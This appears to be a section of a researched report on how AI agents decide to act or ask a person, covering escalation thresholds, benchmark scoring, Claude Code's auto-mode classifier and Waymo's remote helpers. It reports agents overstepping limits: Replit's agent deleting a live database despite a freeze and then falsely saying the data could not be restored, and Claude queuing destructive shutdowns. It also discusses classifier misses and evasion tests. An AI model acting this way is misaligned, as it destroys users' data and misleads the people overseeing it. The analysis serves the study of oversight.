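In invoice software, the action threshold is a number that someone enters in the settings. An agent built on a language model usually has no such number. It reads a case and either goes ahead or asks a person, so its threshold has to be inferred from how often it asks as cases become less certain. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds of eight language models this way. The lowest was barely above a 50% chance of being right. Two were so high that, by the researchers' estimate, those models would usually ask a person even when they were certain to be right.

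### Finding a threshold that nobody set

The eight models came from four families, two from each. The models predicted decisions that people had already made: whether a hotel guest kept or cancelled a booking, whether a lender approved a loan application, whether crowd workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. The recorded decisions served as the correct answers.

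Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received the case and a hint, then gave a one-sentence reason and a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The hint came from a decision tree, a simple statistical model that sorts cases by features such as credit score. For example, the hint might be that lenders approved 91 percent of applicants with a score above 700. Because the hint included the odds of being right, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could measure how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They sampled 250 cases for each condition.

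To summarize each model with one number, they fitted a straight line to its escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50 percent, which they call the model's implicit threshold. For example, a model that escalated 80 percent of cases when the accuracy was 60 percent, and 20 percent when it was 90 percent, would have an implicit threshold of 75 percent. The last column gives the cost ratio that each threshold implies under the rule for the invoices.

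| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

Two models had thresholds of about 54 percent, and four had thresholds of 91 percent or more. Size does not explain the spread. The larger Qwen model is 25 points more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini is 38 points less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A company that upgraded from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would probably see its agent finish far more work alone. The company might attribute this to the new model's greater ability, though much of the change could come from a lower threshold that nobody there chose.

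A single threshold for each model simplifies what the models did. Some escalated more often at a higher accuracy than at a lower one, which no fixed threshold would produce. The thresholds over 100 percent come from extending the line past any possible accuracy, so they show only that those two models escalate very often. None of the eight thresholds is wrong in itself, because the basic prompt didn't say how bad a wrong action or an escalation would be.

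Whether a model escalates also depends on what the decision is about. As a check, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave six of the models dilemmas about whom a driverless car should save in a crash. The models escalated 68 to 100 percent of these dilemmas, and the hint made little difference.

### Confidence does not predict caution

A model might escalate rarely because it accepts a high risk of error or because it overestimates its own accuracy. To separate the two, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran the tests again without the hint. Suppose a model escalates 30 percent of cases without the hint, and also escalates 30 percent with the hint when the accuracy is 85 percent. They then take 85 percent as the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

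By this measure, 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66 percent, were overconfident. The models were right 75 to 80 percent of the time on average, while their self-estimates ranged from 76 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 97 percent for Mixtral 8x7B. In individual conditions, GPT-5-mini's self-estimates ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments. A company that checked only the average would miss these errors and conclude that the model was well calibrated, because its average self-estimate of 80 percent was close to its true accuracy of 78 percent.

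A model's confidence did little to predict its threshold for acting. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimates of its own accuracy, yet it escalated more than almost any other model. GPT-5-mini was slightly underconfident in most conditions but had the lowest threshold. With only eight models, a modest relationship could easily go undetected. The method also assumes that the hint changes only the model's estimate of its chance of being right. If a model acts more readily whenever a prompt contains a statistic, the inferred self-estimate will be wrong. Still, a deployer needs to measure both confidence and threshold, because correcting a model's confidence may not change its threshold.

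### Stating the cost of a mistake

The obvious remedy is to state in the prompt how much worse a wrong answer is than escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence saying it is four times as bad, which makes 75 percent accuracy the right threshold for acting. They then counted how often each model correctly escalated when the accuracy was below 75 percent and acted when it was above. They also tried letting the models reason longer before answering.

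| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, cost and longer reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, the cost sentence alone had almost no effect. Longer reasoning alone didn't help either, because although the model's predictions improved, it also escalated less and so acted on cases it should have escalated. Only combining the cost sentence with longer reasoning helped. GPT-5-mini did improve with the cost sentence alone, perhaps because OpenAI doesn't let users switch its reasoning off completely. The figures for longer reasoning are less precise because they come from 50 cases per condition instead of 250. Even in the best result, about one choice in eight was wrong.

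Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, did much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations that took the accuracy from the hint, converted it to an error rate, multiplied that by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1, the cost of escalating. If the accuracy is 80 percent and the ratio is 4, the expected cost of acting is 0.8, so the model should act. At a ratio of 8 it is 1.6, so the model should escalate. The training covered three of the tasks and six ratios from 2 to 50. Afterwards the model chose correctly every time, including on the film task, which was not in the training, except on hotel bookings with costs in dollars, where it scored 98.3 percent.

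The fine-tuned model had learned to do a calculation with an accuracy figure it was given. Without that hint, it made up a figure, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and did the same arithmetic correctly. Its score fell to about 84 percent, which still overstates its ability. The right threshold is 50 percent at a ratio of 2 and 98 percent at a ratio of 50, so an invented accuracy of 80 percent gives the right decision in almost every case at those ratios. At a ratio of 4, where the true accuracy matters, the model was right only 48 to 68 percent of the time.

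Agents seldom receive a reliable figure for their chance of being right, so the perfect scores don't carry over to deployment. The tests also used single decisions between two options with known costs, not tasks with many steps. The models were small or mid-sized by late 2026 standards, and the leading ones may follow a stated cost more closely. The finding most likely to hold for the leading models is that two models can have very different thresholds when neither is given one.

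### Tests that reward guessing

Some of this readiness to act may come from training, before a deployer has made any choice. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Both are certain to get the same 60 questions right and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The model that answers "I don't know" to those 40 scores 60. The model that guesses gets 10 of them right on average and scores 70, because the test doesn't penalize its 30 wrong answers. A developer that wants to top the leaderboard should therefore prefer the model that guesses. Even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right adds more to the expected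 score than "I don't know", so the best action threshold on such a test is zero.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive only if p is above t. At a threshold of 0.50, the deduction is 1 point and the guesser's score falls from 70 to 40. At 0.75, the deduction is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and the guesser scores −20. The model that admits ignorance scores 60 at both thresholds.

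This is the invoice rule in another form, with a deduction equal to the cost ratio minus one. A deduction of 9 points matches the company that loses $100 on a wrong payment and spends $10 on a check. Ordinary marking, with no deduction, matches a company for which a wrong payment costs no more than a check.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". One of these, SWE-bench, asks a model to fix a fault in real software and checks whether the fix passes a set of tests. A model that stops to ask what the fix should do scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change these benchmarks instead of adding special tests for false answers, because a model that did well on one special test would still lose on all the others. If the instructions state the threshold for answering, one model can also do best at every threshold by adjusting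 to them, an ability that deployers need in agents too.

The argument proves which strategy is best for a test-taker that knows the marking scheme. It does not measure how strongly benchmarks influence training, and developers also have customers who complain about false answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that rewards matter. In its experiments, models earned a reward for answering "I don't know" during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The size of the reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

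### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, made the same complaint about benchmarks when it launched AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. It added the reasonable exception that, although nobody should make up a fact, an attempt that may fail is often useful in writing software.

Artificial Analysis now asks each model 3,000 open-ended questions. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" that measures how often a model guesses. The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, instead of declining or answering in part, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly.

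The leading models differ widely on this measure. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the rate in October was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55 percent for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

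The overall score for Claude Opus 5.5 implies that it got about 65 percent of all questions right and 17 percent wrong, so a guessing rate of 50 percent does not mean that half the answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 percent right and about 5 percent wrong. Setting partial answers aside, about one in five of the answers Claude Opus 5.5 gave was false, compared with one in fourteen for Gemini 4 Carbon. But Claude Opus 5.5 gave more correct answers, so a user who can easily check them might prefer it.

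A model's guessing rate can change quickly from one release to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. A developer can evidently reduce guessing a great deal without losing correct answers, even while most benchmarks still reward guessing. The rate then rose to 59 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that installed each version on release would have seen its agent's readiness to guess change twice without changing any settings itself.

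Google's results for two models show how hard it is to tell a better model from one with a lower threshold for answering. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Gemini 4 Argon, but it also answered about 5 percent of all questions wrongly, compared with about 2 percent for Argon. Carbon may know more, but Argon may also have declined questions it would have got right, in which case some of the improvement comes from Carbon answering more readily. Comparing the two when they answer the same share of questions would help separate these explanations, but the published rates give results at only one level of coverage for each model.

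Benchmarks have begun to penalize wrong guesses. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its main index so that accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10 percent of the total and avoiding wrong answers 5 percent. Under these weights, a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results raises its expected score by answering one more question only if its chance of being right is above about 58 percent. That implies a cost ratio of 2.4, which is better than 1 but much too low for paying invoices. A separate index for models that make quick decisions, which Artificial Analysis (2026) revised in November, goes further by scoring a confident wrong answer below a hesitant one, and two of its tests let the model decline.

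All these figures come from factual questions, and a model that guesses when asked for a date may still be careful when making a bank transfer. The figures are evidence that developers' choices affect how readily models guess, but weaker evidence of how any particular agent will behave.

### Acting only above a lower bound

A deployer can also use a statistical check to decide whether the models should act, instead of relying on their own readiness to ask for help. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes one such check. Three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system averages the probabilities they give to each option, then records the leading option's probability and its lead over the next option.

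The system then searches a store of past debates with known right answers for those with the most similar pair of numbers. Suppose the panel was right in 490 of the nearest 512, or 95.7 percent. The system subtracts perhaps 3 points because the past debates are similar to the new one but not identical. It also subtracts a margin for luck in a limited sample. With k past debates and the settings in the experiments, this margin is about √(3/k), or 7.7 points for 512. That leaves a lower bound of about 85 percent on the chance that the panel is right.

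The user sets the threshold by declaring a budget, the largest share of all cases in which the system may act and be wrong. Wang and colleagues subtract two allowances from it: 3 percentage points for the chance that the lower bound is too high, and 2 for what is lost by summarizing a debate in two numbers. A budget of 20 percent therefore leaves 15 points, and the system acts when the lower bound reaches 85 percent. Until then it continues the debate, and if the bound is still too low after the fourth round, it defers to a person. Wang and colleagues prove that wrong actions stay within the budget if new cases resemble the stored ones and the allowances are large enough.

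They tested the method on six sets of questions. The second column gives the share of questions the panel would have got wrong if it had answered all of them after the last round.

| Question set | Wrong if it never deferred | Budget | Coverage | Accuracy when acting | Wrong actions, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% |
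| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 70.3% | 2.7% |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 9.4% |

On the first four sets the system used only 9 to 12 percent of its budget, but in every row the budget is larger than the error rate of a panel that never deferred, so acting on everything would have met it too. Wang and colleagues had also used the training data to choose budgets so that the system would use no more than a tenth of each. They describe the budgets for MuSR and GPQA, the two smallest sets, as a sign of too little data and not as safe settings for real use.

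A tighter budget would need more past cases. Even if the panel had been right in all 512 nearest debates, the lower bound would be only 92 percent, so with these settings the system would defer every case under a budget below about 13 percent. This is useful when a company starts a new kind of work, because the system defers cases until it has a record to rely on.

Wang and colleagues also compared their method with a plain threshold on the panel's confidence, tuned to give the same coverage. On the first four sets, the two differed in accuracy by less than half a point. They accept that a tuned threshold can do as well, but argue that their method has the advantage of turning a declared budget into a threshold before deployment, with its assumptions stated. However, a company with enough labelled past cases to use the method could use the same cases to tune a plain threshold.

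The lower bound also gives people more work. On LogiQA, the system deferred 72 percent of the questions, and the panel would have answered about seven in ten of those correctly.

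## Coding agents and the permission prompt

Programmers were among the first to delegate long tasks to agents, and the rules for when those agents must ask for approval have changed quickly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits a project's files and runs commands on the programmer's computer. It originally asked for approval by default before every file write and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). By the end of September 2026, most new sessions started in a mode where a second model gives the approval.

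Claude Code's original default took no account of confidence. It required approval to run a project's tests for the fortieth time, just as it did to delete a folder, so most prompts were for harmless actions. Work stopped at each prompt until somebody answered.

### Users who switched the prompts off

Users approved 93 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026. By August the figure was 97 percent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in "bypass" mode, which skips almost every check.

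The invoice rule relied on whoever set the threshold also being able to make people do the checking. Claude Code's users could opt out, and the strict default led many of them to do so, which left them with no check at all.

Claude Code users opted out of permission prompts more often as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, while people with 750 sessions used it over 40 percent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the work Claude Code does between a user's message and the point where it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went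 wrong.

That is probably true of some of them, but an interruption is a weak substitute for a check. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). A deletion can finish before anyone reacts, and nobody is there to interrupt an agent that runs overnight.

The same study offers some evidence on whether better models or lower thresholds caused the change. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest one in a thousand turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, whereas it should have jumped with each new release if better models had been the only cause. Growing trust, which lowers the threshold, fits the smooth rise better, although the users and their tasks were changing too. Among Anthropic's own staff, the models seem to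 have improved and the threshold seems to have fallen. Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

### A classifier in place of the user

Auto mode, which Anthropic launched on 24 March 2026, treats actions differently according to the harm they could do. Claude Code can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because programmers keep past versions and can undo a bad edit. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites, go to a *classifier*, a second model that allows or blocks each one. The exemption for edits follows from the invoice rule, since asking is not worth the interruption when a mistake is very easy to reverse.

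The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Most doubtful cases therefore go back to the agent rather than to a person, which conserves users' limited capacity for review.

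The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The second reconsiders whatever the first flagged, reasoning step by step. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real "overeager" actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside the company.

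| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage blocked, so it can release some of them but can't catch any that the first stage missed. Adding it can therefore only raise the number of misses or leave it unchanged. The size of the rise is uncertain because there are so few cases. Nine misses out of 52 is 17 percent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The 6.6 percent figure doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52 (three would be 5.8 percent and four 7.7), so it may be an average over several runs.

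Adding the second stage lowered the threshold for acting and also made the system better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Suppose the first stage's suspicion scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless actions and one for dangerous ones. If the first stage alone had been relaxed until it blocked only 0.4 percent of harmless actions, it would have let through about 40 percent of dangerous ones. With the second stage's extra reasoning, 17 percent got through.

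Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in every 100,000 actions the second stage prevents about 8,100 wrongful blocks but lets through about 10 more dangerous actions. That is worthwhile if a missed dangerous action does less harm than about 780 wrongful blocks. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, that limit rises to about 7,800. A wrongful block usually means one retry, and 780 retries would be many to accept for saving a branch of code that a colleague can restore, but very few for saving a company's customer records.

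Agents also need the second stage for long tasks, such as working through the night. With the first stage alone, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, and Claude Code would go back to asking the user. With both stages, a session could run for about 5,000 harmless actions before reaching the limit.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had consented to. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code. Anthropic acknowledged the 17 percent, calling auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks but "arguably a regression" for those who reviewed every action carefully.

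### When nobody answers

Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, reports that a version of Claude Code released on 1 July 2026 carried on if the user did not answer its request for direction within 60 seconds. The agent was as ready to ask as before, but a user who was away for longer than that had no say in what it did next. Two version numbers later, Anthropic turned this behavior off by default.

In September Anthropic put a time limit on a different prompt, the one that appears in auto and bypass modes before a dangerous deletion. If nobody answers within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command and suggests that the agent rewrite it, according to the release notes (Anthropic, 2026). Both changes keep unattended work moving, but under the September one an unanswered prompt counts as a refusal.

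### One dangerous command

On 7 August Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, and published a study to justify the change. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier. It published the totals and the number of cases for each of the two ways tester and classifier could disagree, and the remaining counts can be calculated from those.

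| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89 percent. Requiring both to approve would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this decline in attention *approval fatigue*.

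The study measured what human reviewers catch by planting a known error, as Lonkar recommends. The 97 percent approval rate cannot show this. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of commands. Users who refuse 3 percent may be refusing harmless commands as a matter of taste and still missing the dangerous ones.

Anthropic compares that 3 percent with the 39 percent of plans that users reject when Claude presents a whole plan before starting work. Users evidently read some of what the agent shows them, though the two figures measure different things. A user may reject a safe plan because another approach would be better, but seldom has a reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder. Still, plans appear rarely and are written in plain language, and people can tell whether a plan matches what they wanted.

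### How far the result carries

Anthropic ran the study on its own product, chose the commands, and published the result after deciding to change the default. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few dozen, the classifier's 89 percent is based on much less evidence than 1,053 trials suggest. But a 75-point gap is too large for these details to explain, at least for people in the testers' position.

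However, the testers were not working on their own code, so mistakes would have done them almost no harm, and anyone who wanted to finish the job had reason to approve everything. A programmer whose own customers' data is at risk has more reason to read the prompts. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and real users also approve nearly everything.

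The classifier may also have had an easier task than in practice. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a real overeager action tends to look like sensible problem-solving. The March test used real overeager actions, and the classifier missed 17 percent of them, compared with 11 percent in August. Anthropic improved the classifier in between, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The March test can't show how people would have done on those actions, since some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them.

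The August comparison also gives no figure for wrongful blocks, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The 0.4 percent figure from March makes this less of a concern. In outside testing that Anthropic arranged, the classifier still missed 7 percent of actions designed to get past it.

The more serious limitation is the baseline. The study compares the classifier with people who have to answer dozens of prompts, most of them pointless. It has no group of careful reviewers and no group that received only a few important questions. Limiting prompts to a few important questions looks feasible. In the February study, which used Claude to grade almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. If that share held for Claude Code, asking only about irreversible actions would mean eight prompts per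 1,000 actions.

Fewer prompts might not be enough. Even early in a session, before much fatigue could have set in, the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands. Either they didn't care, or a raw line of code is a poor way to ask for permission. A prompt reading "this will permanently delete the customer database" might work better. Anthropic could test this with the same method.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database that customers depend on. Among auto mode sessions, the figure was 2.4 percent. Using real sessions avoids the problem of artificial conditions, but the comparison has other weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages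 are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more often in auto mode, the auto mode percentage will be misleadingly low.

### Whose threshold the default moves

Switching to auto mode changes the action threshold differently depending on how users handled permissions before. The threshold rises for users who had bypassed all checks, because auto mode blocks some actions that used to run. It even sets aside their broadest rules, such as permission to run any Python program, so that the classifier can review those commands. The threshold falls for users who read every prompt. For users who approved prompts without reading them, it stays about the same in practice, and the classifier replaces a check that had stopped working.

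A new default mainly affects people who never chose a setting. Users who had already picked another mode kept it, though some saw a one-time offer to switch. Many users who habitually bypassed the checks would therefore have stayed out of auto mode unless they accepted the offer. The change mostly affected people who were still answering permission prompts, so the argument for it depends on how badly they were reviewing those prompts.

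Some of the companies that Anthropic presents as satisfied customers use different thresholds for different work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on production systems. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all coding but reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three require a human check where a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo, which is consistent with the rule. Anthropic also recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

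### How far the rollout has gone

Auto mode began as an optional preview for teams and reached the cheaper Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic. It became available to everyone on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, as *PSA* (Hall, 2026) also reported. Large companies on the Enterprise plan, and customers using Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, still had to turn it on.

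Since 28 September, Claude Code has started in auto mode on every plan and provider when opened in a terminal or the code editor VS Code, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode. *Choose a permission mode*, in Anthropic's documentation for the product, also gives auto mode as the starting mode for these sessions.

The October rollout goes beyond Claude Code. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organizations. Auto mode was already on by default in Claude Science, Anthropic's app for researchers, wherever it was available, according to Anthropic (2026). For the other apps, the announcement describes only a planned change, so only the change in Claude Code can be considered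 complete.

### A quarter more pull requests

Anthropic also had a commercial argument. At business customers that adopted auto mode, the people who use it "ship about 25% more PRs". A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. Vorwerck adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, but this largely follows from auto mode's design, which removes most of the interruptions.

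Anthropic doesn't say how it arrived at the 25 percent figure, and self-selection could explain much of it. The February study found that people who use Claude Code more also auto-approve more, so those who turned on auto mode while it was optional were probably already heavier users, who would produce more pull requests in any mode. They may also have had work that suited auto mode, such as long, repetitive jobs with automatic tests. Some of the gain is probably real, because an agent finishes sooner when it doesn't have to wait for an answer.

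The staggered rollout offers a better test. From 14 August to late September, auto mode was the default for Team customers but still optional for Enterprise customers. Anthropic could compare how much each group's output changed over those weeks, counting only people who had never chosen a mode. It would also need to count the pull requests that reviewers rejected or later reversed, because the number of pull requests is the kind of easily counted output that Holmström and Milgrom warned about.

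Anthropic's incentives resemble those of the customer-service vendors. Customers who pay by the token (roughly, by the word) spend more when an agent runs longer, while the harm from a wrong command falls mainly on the user. As the Gusto engineer puts it, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." However, Anthropic has stopped charging subscribers for running the classifier, so subscribers have no financial reason to switch it off. Anthropic would also lose customers after a widely reported disaster.

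### A deleted database

One such disaster in July 2025 involved another company, Replit, which makes a coding agent and hosts the software its users build. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the agent. He had declared a freeze and told it to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that the data could not be restored, which turned out to be false. Lemkin described the events publicly as they happened, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

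Lemkin wanted the agent to ask about everything, and nobody had lowered that threshold, but it existed only as text in a conversation and nothing prevented the command from running. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which removes the agent's ability to do this kind of damage however confident it is. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) discusses a database incident in which the main data and the recovery data were both within reach, and makes the general point that the possible damage depends on what an agent is able to do, which a warning in the prompt does not limit.

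A classifier that can block a command is a stronger safeguard than a warning. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode stopped the commands before they ran. But Anthropic's figures suggest that the classifier misses between a tenth and a fifth of dangerous actions. Keeping the agent away from a database that a company must not lose is safer than relying on any threshold.

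### The check before release

Most of what a coding agent writes gets a second check before it affects customers, when somebody reviews the pull request and decides whether to release it. Auto mode removes many of the earlier permission prompts, so reviewers have to catch more of the mistakes. They also have more to review. If auto mode does produce 25 percent more pull requests and the number of reviewers stays the same, each pull request gets a fifth less of their time.

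Some companies want to automate this check too, but fewer than before, according to two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the results for companies that use autonomous agents. In July, 75 percent of respondents said their company already let some changes go live based only on automated tests, or planned to within a year. In August, 56 percent said so. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

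Companies seldom change policy that much in a month, so part of the drop may come from who answered. The surveys drew on separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the August one had only 140 respondents, including some whose companies use no agents. Among respondents with the final say over buying AI, the share fell even further, from 88 to 61 percent, so the drop does not come from the August survey having more of them. The 56 percent also combines 32 percent whose companies already allowed such releases, for certain low-risk agents or changes, with 24 percent whose companies were still building towards them and could drop those plans more easily than a working system.

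In the August survey, 61 percent of respondents whose companies test their AI systems before release said that at least one system had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers during the previous year. Such failures may be a reason for caution, though the survey can't show that they caused the change.

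## Robotaxis that ask a person before proceeding

A driverless taxi that stops to ask a person for permission may block a lane and delay the traffic behind it, whereas a coding agent that does the same holds up only one programmer. Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities and employs people to answer questions from the cars. This system failed in two ways within a month. In San Francisco, too many cars requested help at once, and in Austin, a car sent a sensible question but a person gave the wrong answer.

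### How a car asks, and who decides

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff help driverless vehicles. Most described an arrangement much like Aurora's. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the company's remote specialists can only advise its driverless trucks, which follow a suggestion only if they can do so safely. Tesla was an exception because its staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

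Waymo's reply, by its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, describes how a request works. When the software detects an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of remote agents, and an available agent with the right training takes it. The car keeps driving itself, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before anyone answers. Otherwise, an answer arrives within seconds on average. The software then determines whether to follow the advice based on sensor data. Questions range from whether the car is clean to which path it should take around an obstacle.

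A Waymo car may also send a question as a precaution when it is confident enough to go ahead, so a request is a deferral only when the car waits for the answer. Even then the software makes the final decision, unlike in the invoice example, where the clerk made it. The human agent's answer is meant to be one more piece of evidence.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Waymo was providing 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each agent, so the arrangement works only if most rides need little help. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. A specialist team in the United States handles the most complex tasks, such as responding to a collision.

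McNamara writes that requests per mile have fallen substantially and that Waymo expects them to keep falling. The company's plans depend on this decline. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that Waymo wants a fleet of 20,000. At the February ratio, that would take about 470 agents on duty. If Waymo kept 70, each car would have to ask 85 percent less often for the agents' workload to stay the same. Either better software or a lower threshold for proceeding without an answer could achieve that. Outsiders can't tell which is happening, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in.

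### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars then waited for answers in streets that were already jammed. One resident told Fortune that, to reach him, his Uber driver had to swerve through an intersection crowded with five Waymos outside his apartment. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

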